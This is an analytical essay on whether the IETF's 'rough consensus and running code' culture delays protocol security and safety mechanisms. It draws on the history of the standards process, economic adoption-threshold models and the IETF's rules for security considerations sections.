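# Do rough consensus and running code disadvantage safety mechanisms?

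## How the IETF makes standards and what the slogan means

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is the open body that writes most of the Internet's technical standards. Since 1992 its participants have summed up their way of working as "rough consensus and running code". This roughly means that engineers argue until they have heard the serious objections, nobody counts votes, and working software carries more weight than a well-written document. This approach has produced protocols that billions of people use. But by favoring software that works, and that works with other people's software, the IETF might keep putting off protections that few companies have a reason to build or switch on.

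### Protocols and the people who write them

A protocol is a set of rules by which computers exchange messages. The rules cover the format of a message, which computer sends first, and what the other does when a message arrives damaged or not at all. The Internet Protocol (IP) covers how packets of data carry addresses and cross from one network to the next. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names into those addresses. Two programmers who have never met can write programs that work together if both follow the rules. Engineers call this interoperability, and it is the main reason to write a standard down.

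Nobody has to follow an IETF standard. *The Internet Standards Process* (RFC 2026; Bradner, 1996), which still sets the basic procedure, describes an Internet held together by "voluntary adherence" to open protocols. The IETF has no inspectors and issues no fines. A standard has an effect once vendors build it and network operators turn it on.

The IETF has no member companies either. People take part as individuals, by joining a mailing list or attending a meeting, although employers in the networking business pay for many of them to do so. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft meant to replace the 1996 rules of the same title, defines the IETF as the individuals who participate in its activities. Most of the work happens in working groups, each with a charter to write particular specifications. Related groups form an area, such as routing, under one or more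 area directors. The area directors and the IETF chair make up the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves standards. A separate committee, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), considers the Internet's long-term design and hears appeals.

### From draft to RFC

A specification starts as an Internet-Draft, a public working document that expires after six months unless someone revises it. A working group discusses the draft, usually through many versions, and then recommends it to the group's area director. The steering group announces a "last call" of at least two weeks, or four if the draft did not come from a working group, during which anyone may comment. It then decides whether to approve the draft. It can commission an outside technical review first, and it need not follow the working group's recommendation. If it approves the draft, the RFC Editor publishes it as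 an RFC, short for "Request for Comments", in a numbered series that began in 1969.

Not all RFCs are standards. Some are informational, some describe experiments, and Best Current Practice documents give advice on running networks or set the IETF's own procedures.

On paper the path is short. Geoff Huston, who works at APNIC, the registry that hands out Internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, described one of his own drafts in APNIC's *The making of an RFC in today’s IETF* (2020). The draft needed 28 pages to warn that splitting packets into fragments is unreliable on the public Internet. It took 29 months and 22 revisions, with separate reviews by specialists in operations, routing and transport among others, and Huston still found errors in it at the end. An earlier generation, he recalled, would have published within a month or two and invited corrections. His is one case, told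 by an irritated author, but it was not a freak: the drafts then in the repository had been in development for two years and 17 days on average. (That average includes one draft that was 19 years old.)

### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

RFCs use a few capitalised words to express most of their requirements. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines these words, and *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) adds that they have their special meaning only in capitals.

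- MUST marks an absolute requirement of the specification.
- SHOULD means that an implementer may have good reasons to skip the item in particular circumstances, but has to understand and weigh the full consequences first.
- MAY marks an item as truly optional. One vendor can include it and another leave it out.

Bradner told authors to use these imperatives sparingly, and only where interoperation depends on the behaviour or where they limit behaviour that could do harm. His example of harm is a program that keeps resending data without restraint, which can clog a network for everybody else. The vocabulary has therefore allowed for safety from the start, so an author can make a protection compulsory without claiming that it serves interoperability.

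The definition of MAY causes more trouble for protections than for ordinary features. Software that includes an option must be prepared to work with software that lacks it, except for whatever the option itself provides. If a protocol says only that servers MAY sign their answers, a program that can check signatures must still work with servers that never sign. An attacker who strips the signatures can then pass for one of those servers, unless the program has another way to know that the answers should be signed. By contrast, if one side of a video call lacks background blur, the call still goes through and nobody is less protected than they think.

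Even a MUST applies only to people who want to say that their software conforms. If it requires software to include a feature, the operator can still switch that feature off. Bradner also warned that the security effects of ignoring a requirement "may be very subtle", and he asked authors to explain them, since most implementers would have missed the discussions behind the text.

### The quarrel of 1992

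The slogan came out of a fight over who would decide the Internet's future. Huston's *Running code at IETF* (APNIC, 2021) gives the background. In the 1970s and 1980s, each large computer maker sold its own networking system, such as IBM's SNA or Digital's DECnet, and customers who bought one maker's mainframe were stuck with that maker's equipment. The International Organization for Standardization and its partners set out to fix this with a vendor-neutral family of protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which governments wrote into their purchasing rules. Meanwhile, the US Defense Department's research agency had paid for a working implementation of the rival Internet protocols, TCP/IP, and Berkeley gave it away with its Unix operating system.

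By 1991 the Internet was growing faster than its addressing and routing could comfortably handle. The RFC Editor's *Towards the Future Internet Architecture*, published that December, includes the view that engineers should let TCP/IP "strangle in its success" and move to OSI. Many of the people who had built the Internet protocols wanted to solve the new problems within them. But in mid-1992 the IAB published a statement in favour of basing IP's further development on OSI's Connectionless Network Service, the OSI counterpart to IP. A fierce reaction ended the board's plan, and the IETF reorganised itself, including the IAB.

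The slogan comes from a talk that David Clark of MIT gave at the IETF meeting in July 1992. One of his slides, from *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Clark, 1992), reads "We reject: kings, presidents and voting." Clark wrote that the engineers believed instead in "rough consensus and running code". BMann Consulting's *Rough Consensus And Running Code* reproduces the slide.

Clark was less certain in the rest of the talk than that line suggests. He called OSI yesterday's standards elephant and told the room that today's was "right here". He also described the trade-offs facing a growing organisation: an open process lets every voice be heard but a closed one makes progress, and a quick process keeps up with reality but a slow one leaves time to think. He listed "cyber-terrorists" among the forces that would shape the network, so he was aware of security threats when he wrote the motto.

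In *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006), the historian Andrew Russell interprets the slogan as expressing the engineers' political as well as technical values. The slogan was also the winning side's account of the contest with OSI. In a later book, Russell argues that OSI's old-fashioned governance was in an important sense more open than the Internet's, because the Internet's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the US Defense Department. This description of the book's argument comes from a summary by Andrew Sullivan, quoted in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026).

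### What each half means

"Rough consensus" replaced majority voting by representatives, which was how the formal bodies of the time decided on proposals. Huston explains that the IETF instead judges a proposal by whether it makes sense to the proposer's peers, regardless of the proposer's employer. The people running a working group have to consider objections but need not satisfy all of them, and numbers alone do not settle a dispute. In the IETF (2026) minutes of a July meeting on process, Colin Perkins notes that even a 99% majority cannot override a valid technical objection that nobody has resolved. In 1992 the phrase was aimed equally at the IAB, which had tried to set a direction by announcement.

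"Running code" was a jibe at OSI, which IETF people dismissed as paperwork about products that did not exist, but it also expressed a serious requirement. A specification is a bad standard, regardless of the vote, unless it is complete and clear enough for a stranger to build software from it alone that works with everyone else's.

Over time the phrase has gained another use. *Improving Awareness of Running Code* (Sheffer and Farrel, 2016) gives several benefits of writing software before a specification becomes an RFC, including finding out whether people can understand the specification and whether enough of them are interested in implementing it. A protection may be clearly specified and still attract too little interest, only because no vendor expects to earn anything by building it.

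### What the rules require

The IETF's procedure is looser than the motto suggests. Bradner's 1996 document lists prior implementation and testing as a goal of the whole process but requires them only at the later stages. It set up three levels: Proposed Standard, Draft Standard and Internet Standard. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011; RFC 6410) merged the upper two.

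| Stage | Running code that the rules ask for |
|---|---|
| Internet-Draft | None. Authors may list known implementations in an optional section, which comes out before publication |
| Proposed Standard | Usually none. The steering group may ask for experience if a specification affects core protocols or could have a large effect on operations |
| Draft Standard (until 2011) | Two independent, interoperable implementations, covering every option and feature |
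| Internet Standard (since 2011) | Two independent, interoperating implementations in widespread use, and no unused features that greatly complicate the software |

The upper stages of the standards track have rules that could work against security mechanisms. Under the Draft Standard rule, a document could not advance until any security option that only one vendor had built was removed. The 2011 wording is milder because it applies only to unused features that add a lot of complexity. It could still apply to a security feature that nobody switches on, since cryptography is usually complex.

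These rules rarely apply, though, because few documents advance that far. Huston counted 4,832 standards-track RFCs in August 2021, of which 3,806 (79%) were Proposed Standards and 122 (2.5%) were Internet Standards. Only 26 of the 122 dated from the decade after the 2011 reform, which was meant to make promotion easier.

Kolkman, Bradner and Turner (2014), in *Characterization of Proposed Standards*, accept as normal that most popular IETF protocols stay at the first stage, Proposed Standard. Bradner (1996) had told implementers to treat a Proposed Standard as immature and advised against deploying it where disruption would matter. By 2014 the IETF officially described Proposed Standards as good enough for ordinary product development. Kolkman and colleagues justify the change mainly by citing stricter review, which generally includes a security review. They mention implementations as a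 further strength "in many cases", but keep the statement that a Proposed Standard usually needs no implementation. Salz and Bradner also keep that statement in the May 2026 draft of their replacement for the 1996 rules. The draft had reached working group last call by July 2026, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page.

### How far practice has moved

Huston writes in the 2021 APNIC article that formal validation of running code has become "largely forgotten IETF mythology". He overstates the change when he says the process has dropped the requirement. Housley and colleagues removed the formal report on interoperability testing, but Internet Standard status still requires two working implementations. Almost nobody applies for that status, though, so he is right about the practical result. The earlier APNIC article offers an explanation. RFCs used to be commentary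 on software that already ran, and that software was the reference point, whereas programmers are now supposed to conform to the text.

The use of running code varies across the IETF. The main routing group asks for two implementations before a draft can proceed. Some DNS software vendors, tired of the stream of new features, write no code for a draft until it has become a Proposed Standard. Huston would like running code to be part of the peer review of every candidate standard, though he concedes that this adds work at the start.

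Running code can also help a draft when no rule requires it. Sheffer and Farrel encourage authors to list their implementations in the draft. They write that working groups may use this information as they see fit, and that drafts with code might get preferential treatment and move along faster. They do not specify whether groups should prefer such drafts, or how strongly. For safety mechanisms, an informal preference could matter more than the formal stages of the standards track. Nearly all standards stop at a stage with no general implementation requirement, so a missing implementation will not usually keep a protection from becoming an RFC. If the culture does hold protections back, it has to do so less formally, through which drafts working groups choose to work on, or later, through what vendors build and operators switch on.

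### What counts as a safety mechanism

A safety mechanism is a protocol feature meant to prevent harm. Bradner's limit on resending data is one, because it protects a shared network from a badly behaved program. Most of the disputed cases concern security and privacy, such as signatures that expose a forged DNS answer or encryption that stops an eavesdropper from reading a web page.

Users can see that a new video format works because the video plays, but they notice no change when a safety mechanism stops a forgery or keeps an eavesdropper from learning anything. An ordinary interoperability test is a poor guide to whether a protection is present, because two programs can exchange messages without one. Testers can learn more by sending a forged message and checking that the software rejects it. That shows that the mechanism stops an attack somebody has thought of, but it doesn't show the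 operator how many real attacks the mechanism has prevented. The operator does hear about it when a protection goes wrong, as when an expired certificate locks out legitimate users and they complain.

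## The argument that the process disadvantages safety, premise by premise

The IETF seldom requires working code before it publishes a standard, so any harm its culture does to protections has to come about less directly. The argument that it does harm them has four premises:

1. The process favours what people have already built and deployed.
2. Engineers build safety mechanisms late, because the people who would pay for them are not the people who would benefit.
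3. So the process defers safety mechanisms.
4. Deferral makes them more expensive to add.

If all four premises hold, the Internet ends up with weaker protection than its users would choose, and the problem gets harder to fix as the network grows. Two of the premises are about the IETF. The other two, about who pays and the harm done by delay, could be true under any standards process, so someone can accept both without blaming the IETF.

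### Favouring what already runs

In slides for IEPG (2018), an informal gathering about running the Internet, the routing engineer Haas describes how the first premise works in practice. A draft reaches the steering group's review with no protection for the connections it uses. Its supporters reply with something like "this is coded and deployed". Somebody then adds optional text about IPsec, a general-purpose way to encrypt and authenticate Internet traffic, and the draft moves on. Haas calls the added text a security "fig leaf". The slides are one engineer's complaint about routing protocols and include no count of how often this happens.

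Thomson and Pauly (2021), in the IAB document *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, describe a similar habit among implementers. When a protocol is new, everybody cares most about getting programs to work together. The wish to deploy can lead implementers to build a reduced set of features and put off the parts for negotiating newer versions or extensions. Protections added later usually depend on those parts, though the parts are not protections themselves.

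The IAB has also given advice that could bias the choice of work. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) used case studies to find out why some protocols spread and others don't. Writing partly for steering group members who decide whether to charter a working group, they suggest asking whether implementers are ready to build the technology and whether customers, especially well-known ones, are ready to deploy it. These are sensible questions if the aim is to avoid years of wasted work, but a protection that mainly benefits people other than those who build or deploy it will do badly on both.

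One objection is that running code can be security code. In 2015 a participant on a cryptography mailing list worried that a well-funded opponent could stall any security protocol in an open committee. One answer, in Huitema's message *asymmetric attacks on crypto-protocols* (2015), was that running code can counterbalance rough consensus, because the original group can deploy anyway and win early adopters. Secure Shell (SSH), which lets an administrator control a distant computer over a protected connection, spread in roughly this way, with its code open before its specification was. A preference for running code therefore hurts safety only if the safety code comes late, so the first premise depends on the second.

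A more serious objection is that the preference may come from the market rather than the IETF's process. Many of the successful protocols that Thaler and Aboba examined began outside the IETF, which improved them only once their success was certain. HTTP, the web's protocol, at first had no way to keep a credit card number confidential, and its basic login method sent passwords unencrypted. Thaler and Aboba remark that many successful protocols would not pass the steering group's review today. If they are right, the IETF is stricter than the people who choose what to install, but it often applies its standards too late to matter. Refusing to publish a popular insecure protocol doesn't stop people from using it.

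### Who pays and who benefits

A company that signs its outgoing email pays for the software and the staff time, but much of the benefit goes to the recipients, who can recognise forgeries. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Thaler and Aboba conclude that protocols succeed most easily when the organisations that have to install and run them also gain the most from them.

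SSH had that advantage, because an organisation that switched to it protected its own passwords on its own machines without anyone else's cooperation. The alternatives offered comparable benefits but were harder to deploy. One needed a separate login server, and IPsec needed certificates or keys that both ends had agreed in advance. Either could require work from people who got nothing directly in return.

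The second premise is therefore false of some safety mechanisms, and true of some features that have nothing to do with safety. Multicast between networks, for example, lets a broadcaster send one copy of a video stream and have routers duplicate it for many viewers. Applications get most of the benefit, but every router along the path has to support it, and a provider that charges for bandwidth could lose money by helping its customers use less. In 2008, Thaler and Aboba counted it as a failure after many years of trying. Features like this are held back because the benefit goes to people other than those who have to support them, which is also true of many protections, though not because they are protections.

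### The arithmetic of waiting

The effect of an externality on adoption is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let a network adopt a protection if

s + v·k ≥ c

where s is the benefit it gets alone, v is the benefit it gets from each other adopter, k is the number of other adopters, and c is the cost. With s = 0, v = 2 and c = 60, the network waits for 30 others. With s = 20 and c = 15, it adopts alone, whatever anybody else does. The smallest k that satisfies the inequality is the network's adoption threshold.

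Suppose 100 networks all have the first set of numbers. If they all adopted, each would get 2 × 99 = 198 for a cost of 60. But the first to adopt would pay 60 and get nothing, so none does.

The problem remains after some networks have joined, perhaps because a government ordered them to. With 20 adopters, the next network would gain 40 and pay 60, so it stays out. Joining would also give 2 to each of the 20 adopters, or 40 in all, but the network has no reason to count that. The 21 networks together would be 20 better off if it joined.

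Ozment and Schechter (2006) give the general version in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*. User i has a cost cᵢ and a benefit bᵢ(A), which depends on the set A of adopters and never falls as that set grows. Adoption by everyone in A is worthwhile for society if the sum of bᵢ(A) − cᵢ over its members is positive. It will happen unaided only if the users can join one at a time, in some order, so that each user's benefit exceeds its cost when it joins. A bootstrapping problem is a case where a group would gain by adopting together but nobody will start.

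A change that is worthwhile overall can still leave some adopters worse off. The winners could in principle compensate them, but the gains are usually small and spread across many users, which makes the money hard to collect. A government can instead order the losers to adopt the change, but then it has to pay them or put up with their resistance.

The size of the problem depends on how quickly the benefit grows as more users adopt. In the formula above, every new adopter adds the same amount, which is the assumption behind Metcalfe's law. Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve from Odlyzko and Tilly in which early adopters add the most. If a fraction x of users has adopted, each adopter gets a benefit of ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1 and M is the benefit at full adoption. If M = 5 and the cost of adopting is 2, adoption becomes worthwhile at 40% of users under the linear formula and at a little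 over 4% under the logarithmic one. Nobody has measured which curve fits a given protection, so these models are more useful for explaining why adoption stalls than for predicting where.

Authentication, which lets a receiver check who sent a message, has a further difficulty when signatures are optional, because the receiver can't tell whether an unsigned message is forged or comes from someone who never signs. Ozment and Schechter point out that receivers who accept unsigned email lose most of the benefit of signatures, but rejecting it cuts them off from everyone who hasn't adopted signatures.

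Suppose that, in the example with 100 networks, a network that rejects unsigned messages also loses 1 for each network that doesn't sign. It now needs 2k ≥ 60 + (99 − k), so its threshold rises from 30 to 53. The threshold rises because rejecting unsigned messages means giving up valuable connections to the networks that don't sign.

### Moving the threshold

Policy can change every term in the formula. Starting again from the network that waits for 30 others:

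| Change | Benefit alone (s) | Cost (c) | Other adopters needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A subsidy pays 20 of the cost | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| The protection comes bundled with a feature worth 30 to its user | 30 | 60 | 15 |
| Better tools cut the cost to 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Bundling and better tools together | 30 | 10 | 0 |

(The bundled feature is free here. In practice it has a cost of its own, which reduces the effect.)

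A mandate works differently, because it can supply the first adopters without changing anyone else's calculation. If a government compels 30 of the 100 networks to adopt, the other 70 follow by choice, but if it compels only 29, no others follow. A large organisation can have the same effect without intending to. A company with 31 offices, each making the calculation above, can switch them all at once and give every office its 30 partners. Ozment and Schechter point out that companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices.

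Their case studies show how these methods can fall short. Credit card companies required online merchants to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, and merchants and banks adopted it. But by 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates for encrypted websites, compared with 40 million registered names in .com alone. The mandate had not led to enough adoption for other sites to join on their own.

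IPsec found a steady use in virtual private networks, which connect an organisation's staff to its own servers. This did not encourage adoption elsewhere, because one company's private network has no value to outsiders. In the formula, k rose while v stayed at zero for everyone else. The number of adopters can therefore grow without giving others more reason to adopt.

Ozment and Schechter expected that a mixture of subsidies, government mandates and bundling would be enough to get networks to adopt DNSSEC, the IETF's system of signed domain name records, but they left open how long that would take.

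### Cascades and the shape of the network

Real networks differ in their costs, and one network's decision can prompt another's. *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) simulated this for the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce the addresses they can reach. Researchers had proposed several ways to secure BGP, but no Internet provider had adopted any.

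The simulation starts with a few networks that have already adopted. In each round, every other network adopts if its immediate gain in security exceeds a fixed cost. The simulation stops when no more networks adopt. Chan and colleagues measured the gain as the increase in the probability that a random bit of a network's traffic is safe from diversion by one malicious network elsewhere, and expressed the cost in the same units.

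When the 25 best-connected networks adopted first and the scheme signed the whole route, all the other networks joined if they required a gain of 2.3 percentage points or less (a cost of 0.023 in the model), but hardly any joined if they required more. The same abrupt change appeared in every simulation.

A made-up case shows why such a small difference can matter so much. Suppose 100 networks have costs of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 198, with s = 0 and v = 2. The first network adopts at once. The second needs one other adopter, the third needs two, and so on, so each adoption brings in the next network until all 100 have adopted. If the tenth network's cost is 20 instead of 18, it needs ten other adopters, but only nine networks have adopted. The eleventh also needs ten, so adoption stops at nine.

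Adoption also depends on who goes first. Chan and colleagues compared the large central networks with US government institutions and US universities as first adopters. Even with a tenth as many members, the central networks could set off full adoption at adoption costs much higher than either other group could overcome, because they carry most of the traffic.

The figure of 0.023 is not a forecast, because Chan and colleagues say they can't convert it into money, and they gave every network the same threshold and no ability to plan ahead. The abrupt break is more believable than its exact position, because it still appeared after changes to the map, the attacker and the traffic.

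Some networking technologies help two networks only if every network on a path between them has adopted too. Goldberg and Liu (2018), in *The Diffusion of Networking Technologies*, model this by assuming that a network u adopts once doing so would make it part of a connected group of at least θ(u) adopters, counting itself. They look for the smallest set of initial adopters that eventually leads every network to adopt.

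In a hypothetical row of five networks, A to E, each has a threshold of three. If A and B adopt first, C joins to make three, and then D and E follow. If A and E adopt first, no others join, because B and D could each make only a group of two and C has no neighbour that has adopted. Both cases start with two early adopters, so a model that only counts them would treat the two cases as equal.

Goldberg and Liu give an efficient algorithm that finds a set of starters at most about r·ℓ·log n times the smallest possible size, where n is the number of networks, r is the greatest distance between any two of them, and ℓ is the number of different thresholds. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can do better than a logarithmic factor in general (assuming P ≠ NP). In practice, a regulator would have trouble using the method because networks keep their thresholds private and many are in countries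 that may not cooperate.

None of these models includes a standards body, yet protections still stall in them because of costs and benefits alone. That weakens the case for blaming the IETF. But the people who write a standard influence those costs and benefits. They can make a protection simple or complicated to run, and put it in the base protocol or leave it as a separate purchase. Chan and colleagues suggest dividing an expensive protocol into stages, each of which repays its own cost. The IETF can't order anyone to adopt a protocol, so design work like this is most of what it can do about adoption thresholds.

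### Three kinds of deferral

The third premise uses one word for three different outcomes, and the IETF has much more control over some of them than others.

| Kind of deferral | Who decides | Could a standards culture cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Left out: the specification contains no protection | Authors, working group and steering group | Yes, directly |
| Optional: software can conform without the protection, or operators may leave it off | The working group allows the choice; vendors and operators make it | Yes, by allowing the choice |
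| Standardised but unused: a finished specification exists and few people use it | Vendors, operators and their customers | Only in part, through a design that is costly or hard to run |

The File Transfer Protocol (FTP) is an example of a protection left out. *SoK* (Fiebig, Lichtblau and colleagues, 2016), a survey of how protocol design leads to insecure configurations, dates FTP's first description to 1971 and the document on running it over an encrypted connection to 2005. The IETF did not exist until 1986, so it can be responsible for at most 19 years of that 34-year gap.

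In *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, an Internet-Draft that has since expired, Trammell (2019) blames the poor record of optional protections on uncertain incentives and on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a warning about it. Suppose one connection in a million is an attack and one in a thousand fails a security check for an innocent reason, such as an expired key. Then about 1,000 alarms in every 1,001 are false. An operator who sees only false alarms will be tempted to switch the check off, and if the protection is optional, the standard allows this.

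IPsec is the clearest case of a protection that vendors built and few people used. According to slides from the 2003 USENIX Security conference, it was already part of Windows, Solaris and Cisco's products, but people really only used it for virtual private networks. Thaler and Aboba distinguish three ways a protocol can fail: no mainstream implementations, no deployment, and no use. IPsec clearly had mainstream implementations, so it didn't fail in the first way.

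This history is the best objection to the third premise. The IETF wrote a security protocol for the whole Internet without waiting for demand, and vendors didn't wait either, but customers were slow to adopt it. A list of security standards that nobody uses is weak evidence that the IETF neglects security, and might even suggest that it writes security standards too readily. Missing or optional protections support the premise better, as in Haas's account of drafts that reach final review with no security protections.

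Deferral can also be a reasonable choice. Thaler and Aboba observe that attackers often take an interest in a protocol's flaws only after it has become popular enough to be a useful target. Designers who add every protection at the start will spend some effort on protocols that are never attacked because they never become popular.

### Whether waiting costs more

Much of the evidence for the fourth premise comes from old software that can't cope with change. Thomson and Pauly report that unused mechanisms fail most often. Programmers may have implemented them wrongly years earlier without finding out, because no message ever used them. When engineers introduced new kinds of signature in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, some existing software broke. The longer faulty software stays in service, the harder it is to correct. Somebody has to find the fault, identify the vendor,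 wait for a fix and persuade operators to install it. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, add economic obstacles to practical ones like these, and expect the cost of adding security to rise with adoption.

Repairs are still possible. EDNS, an extension mechanism for the domain name system, ran into servers that mishandled it. Other software worked around them by turning EDNS off, so the faulty servers could stay as they were. Eventually enough of the Internet depended on EDNS for operators to agree to remove the workaround on a "flag day". The repair worked, but Thomson and Pauly say that it took an enormous coordination effort and that a small number of servers and the names they served became unreachable for most users.

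Putting off security did less harm in the case of SSH. Its first version was vulnerable to an attacker positioned between the two computers, and a second version fixed several of its technical faults. Thaler and Aboba conclude that a protocol can survive security flaws if it is extensible enough for later versions to fix them, but that flaws tend to be fatal when extensibility is limited. If they are right, postponing the extension mechanism does the most harm, and Thomson and Pauly say that a rush to deploy can cause this delay.

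The premise also rests on the wrong comparison if it weighs the burden of adding a protection now against the burden of adding it in ten years. A protection can make a new protocol harder to deploy just when it is competing for users. The web spread quickly because it was easy to set up, and security became an issue only after that. If its designers had insisted on encryption in the early 1990s, the result might have been a safer web, or a different and equally insecure system might have taken its place. Nobody can test which would have happened. Adding protection late is often a large burden, but it doesn't follow that adding it early would have been a smaller one once the risk of the protocol failing is included.

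### Other explanations for the same history

Suppose that protections on the Internet really have come late. The IETF's culture is one possible cause, and there are at least four others.

**Incentives.** The adoption models include only costs, benefits and a network of independent decision-makers. If these are enough to explain the adoption problem, a standard written by a committee of governments or a single company would have faced it too.

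**Bad design.** Fiebig and colleagues describe a class of protocols whose designers tried to stop every conceivable attack by a strong opponent. These protocols are often hard to deploy and maintain, and operators leave security features unused because the software is complex and the documentation is poor. The 2003 conference slides list IPsec's method for agreeing on keys as "getting a total rewrite". The rewrite had been planned for 2001 and was still unfinished.

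A scheme's design can affect its adoption even when the incentives have the same structure. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a realistic attacker sees only the routing messages sent to its own network. Against that attacker, schemes that sign the whole route could spread at up to ten times the maximum cost at which weaker schemes could spread. Against an attacker who can eavesdrop anywhere, signing the whole route had almost no advantage over protecting just the origin and the first step.

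However, the IETF's process can contribute to bad design. A working group can follow it faithfully and produce an unusable protection by adding an option to answer each objection. That would be a fault in the process, but not a bias towards running code.

The early Internet connected people who mostly knew and trusted each other. Fiebig and colleagues date this period to roughly 1960–1988 and note that David Clark, who coined the IETF's slogan, didn't use the word "security" in his paper on the design philosophy of the Internet protocols. Designers who expect no attackers will leave out defences whatever decision rule they use.

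**Weak computers and restrictive laws.** Trammell's draft adds that early computers could not protect traffic with cryptography, and that licensing rules and legal bans, including export controls, restricted the distribution of cryptography. *Optional Security is Not*, a review of the draft on an IETF mailing list, suggests the narrower claim that the machines could do the calculations, but not fast enough for routine use.

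### Evidence that would separate them

The explanations predict different things, so it should be possible to tell them apart, at least roughly.

If incentives alone explain how protections fare, protections should do about as well in the IETF as other features whose benefits go to strangers. Multicast fits this prediction, but it is only one case. A protection should also do about equally badly in different standards bodies if the same people bear the burden of it. If the IETF's culture matters, working groups should have neglected some protections even though the people who would have borne the burden wanted them. SSH is evidence against this, since users adopted it eagerly and the IETF standardised it.

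The role of design is easier to test. If the protection and the standards body stay the same but installation becomes much simpler, a sharp rise in use would mean that the earlier design or the earlier tools were at fault. The IETF might still be partly at fault, because the result would not explain why the simpler version came second.

Trust and law can each explain only gaps from certain periods. Naive trust can't explain the gaps in a protocol designed by people who had lived through the worms and break-ins of the 1990s. The United States relaxed its export rules for encryption considerably in 2000, so those rules can explain little about delays that began later. They also can't explain why a protocol lacks a protection that uses no cryptography, such as a limit on how fast a program may resend data.

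Optional protections are harder to assess because most of them were also added late. The reviewer of Trammell's draft asked whether all of his case studies were about what happens "if you add security later". To find out whether optionality itself does harm, one would have to compare protocols that had an optional protection from the start with protocols where it was compulsory from the start.

There is some statistical evidence. In *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (2015), Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin applied data mining to RFCs and found that extensions aimed at security were the most likely to fail among new application and transport protocols. They describe the work as preliminary. *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* (2017) covers about 250 RFCs and reports that protocols needing Internet-wide adoption face greater challenges, which is consistent with the threshold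 models.

Neither result can show that the IETF's process is to blame, because both samples contain only RFCs and there is no other process to compare it with. Studying RFCs also misses failures where a working group left a protection out, because such a protection never gets its own RFC. Yet this is the kind of deferral that the IETF controls most directly. Finding these cases would mean searching old drafts and mailing lists for protections that somebody proposed and the group dropped.

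## Requiring authors to discuss security and implementers to build it

The IETF can require its authors to consider security before it publishes their work, although it can't make anyone turn a protection on. Since 1993, every RFC has had to include a section on security. Since 2002, IETF policy has also required standard protocols to include strong security, which implementers must build even if some operators never turn it on. If these rules work, they should reduce the kind of deferral that the IETF controls most directly, which is working groups leaving protections out.

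### One sentence in 1993

A single sentence in *Instructions to RFC Authors* (Postel, 1993) created the duty to discuss security. It requires every RFC to have a section near the end that "discusses the security considerations of the protocol or procedures" it is mainly about. Jon Postel, who edited the RFC series, did not say what the discussion should cover or how an author could judge whether it was adequate. In his own security section, he wrote that the document raised no security issues and referred the reader to Section 6, which is about introductions. The security rule is in Section 8, so he had probably renumbered the sections and missed the cross-reference.

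Authors with nothing to say about security could use the stock sentence "Security issues are not discussed in this memo." In *Thou Shalt Discuss Security*, Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues (2019) found this sentence in RFC 1060, from 1990, and identified it as the first security considerations section in the RFC series. But RFC 1123, which set requirements for the application software on Internet computers, already had one in 1989. The mistake may come from ordering the RFCs by number, since RFC 1060 has the lower number but the later date.

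The older section, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Security Considerations*, is also the better one. It says that a full discussion is beyond the document's scope, but it lists the passages that deal with security, so a reader could at least find the problems. These include the passages on the email commands VRFY and EXPN, which can reveal whose mailboxes a server holds.

Most authors were including a security section well before Postel required one. Whitaker and colleagues found one in 27% of the RFCs before the mandate (RFC 1543), or roughly 400 documents. Only about 480 RFC numbers lie between 1060 and 1542, so the practice must have become common around 1990. One of the study's headings puts the jump in the year before the mandate, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. But the early sections averaged 39 words, so many can't have contained much more than the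 stock reply.

### What the 2003 guidelines ask for

In early 1997, participants in a security workshop run by the IAB agreed that no new protocol should worsen the overall security of the Internet. Atkinson (1997) drew on that meeting to draft advice for authors, *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, but the draft expired. In July 2003, ten years after the mandate, the IETF published RFC 3552, which has the same title. In it, Rescorla and Korver (2003) begin by admitting that security considerations sections had historically been "relatively weak".

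Much of their document is a tutorial that starts from a threat model, a statement of what the designers assume an attacker can do. On the Internet, authors should assume that the computers at both ends have not been compromised and that the attacker controls nearly everything between them. The attacker can read any packet, delete it, change it undetectably, or inject a forged one that seems to come from a trusted machine.

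Authors then have to consider at least six kinds of attack:

- eavesdropping
- replay, which means recording a genuine message and sending it again
- inserting forged messages
- deleting messages
- modifying messages
- man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker poses as each side to the other

They also have to identify how somebody could overload the system until it stops serving its users (denial of service). A list like this is useful because a defence against one attack often doesn't stop another. Rescorla and Korver give the example of a customer's encrypted order. An attacker who can't read the order can still capture it and send it again, making the customer pay twice.

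For each attack, authors must state whether the protocol resists it, is vulnerable to it, or treats it as out of scope, and they must explain any exclusions. The guidelines also recommend, but do not strictly require, a clear description of the risk that remains once all defences are in place.

Two further rules address common excuses. An author who relies on a lower-layer security protocol must specify which protections it is supposed to provide. The routing drafts that Haas complained about in 2018, with their optional paragraph on IPsec, look like what this rule was meant to stop, though it had already been in force for 15 years. Authors also may not assume that a firewall will keep attackers out, because protocols designed for closed networks often end up on the open Internet, networks that look isolated may not be, and insiders are already behind the firewall.

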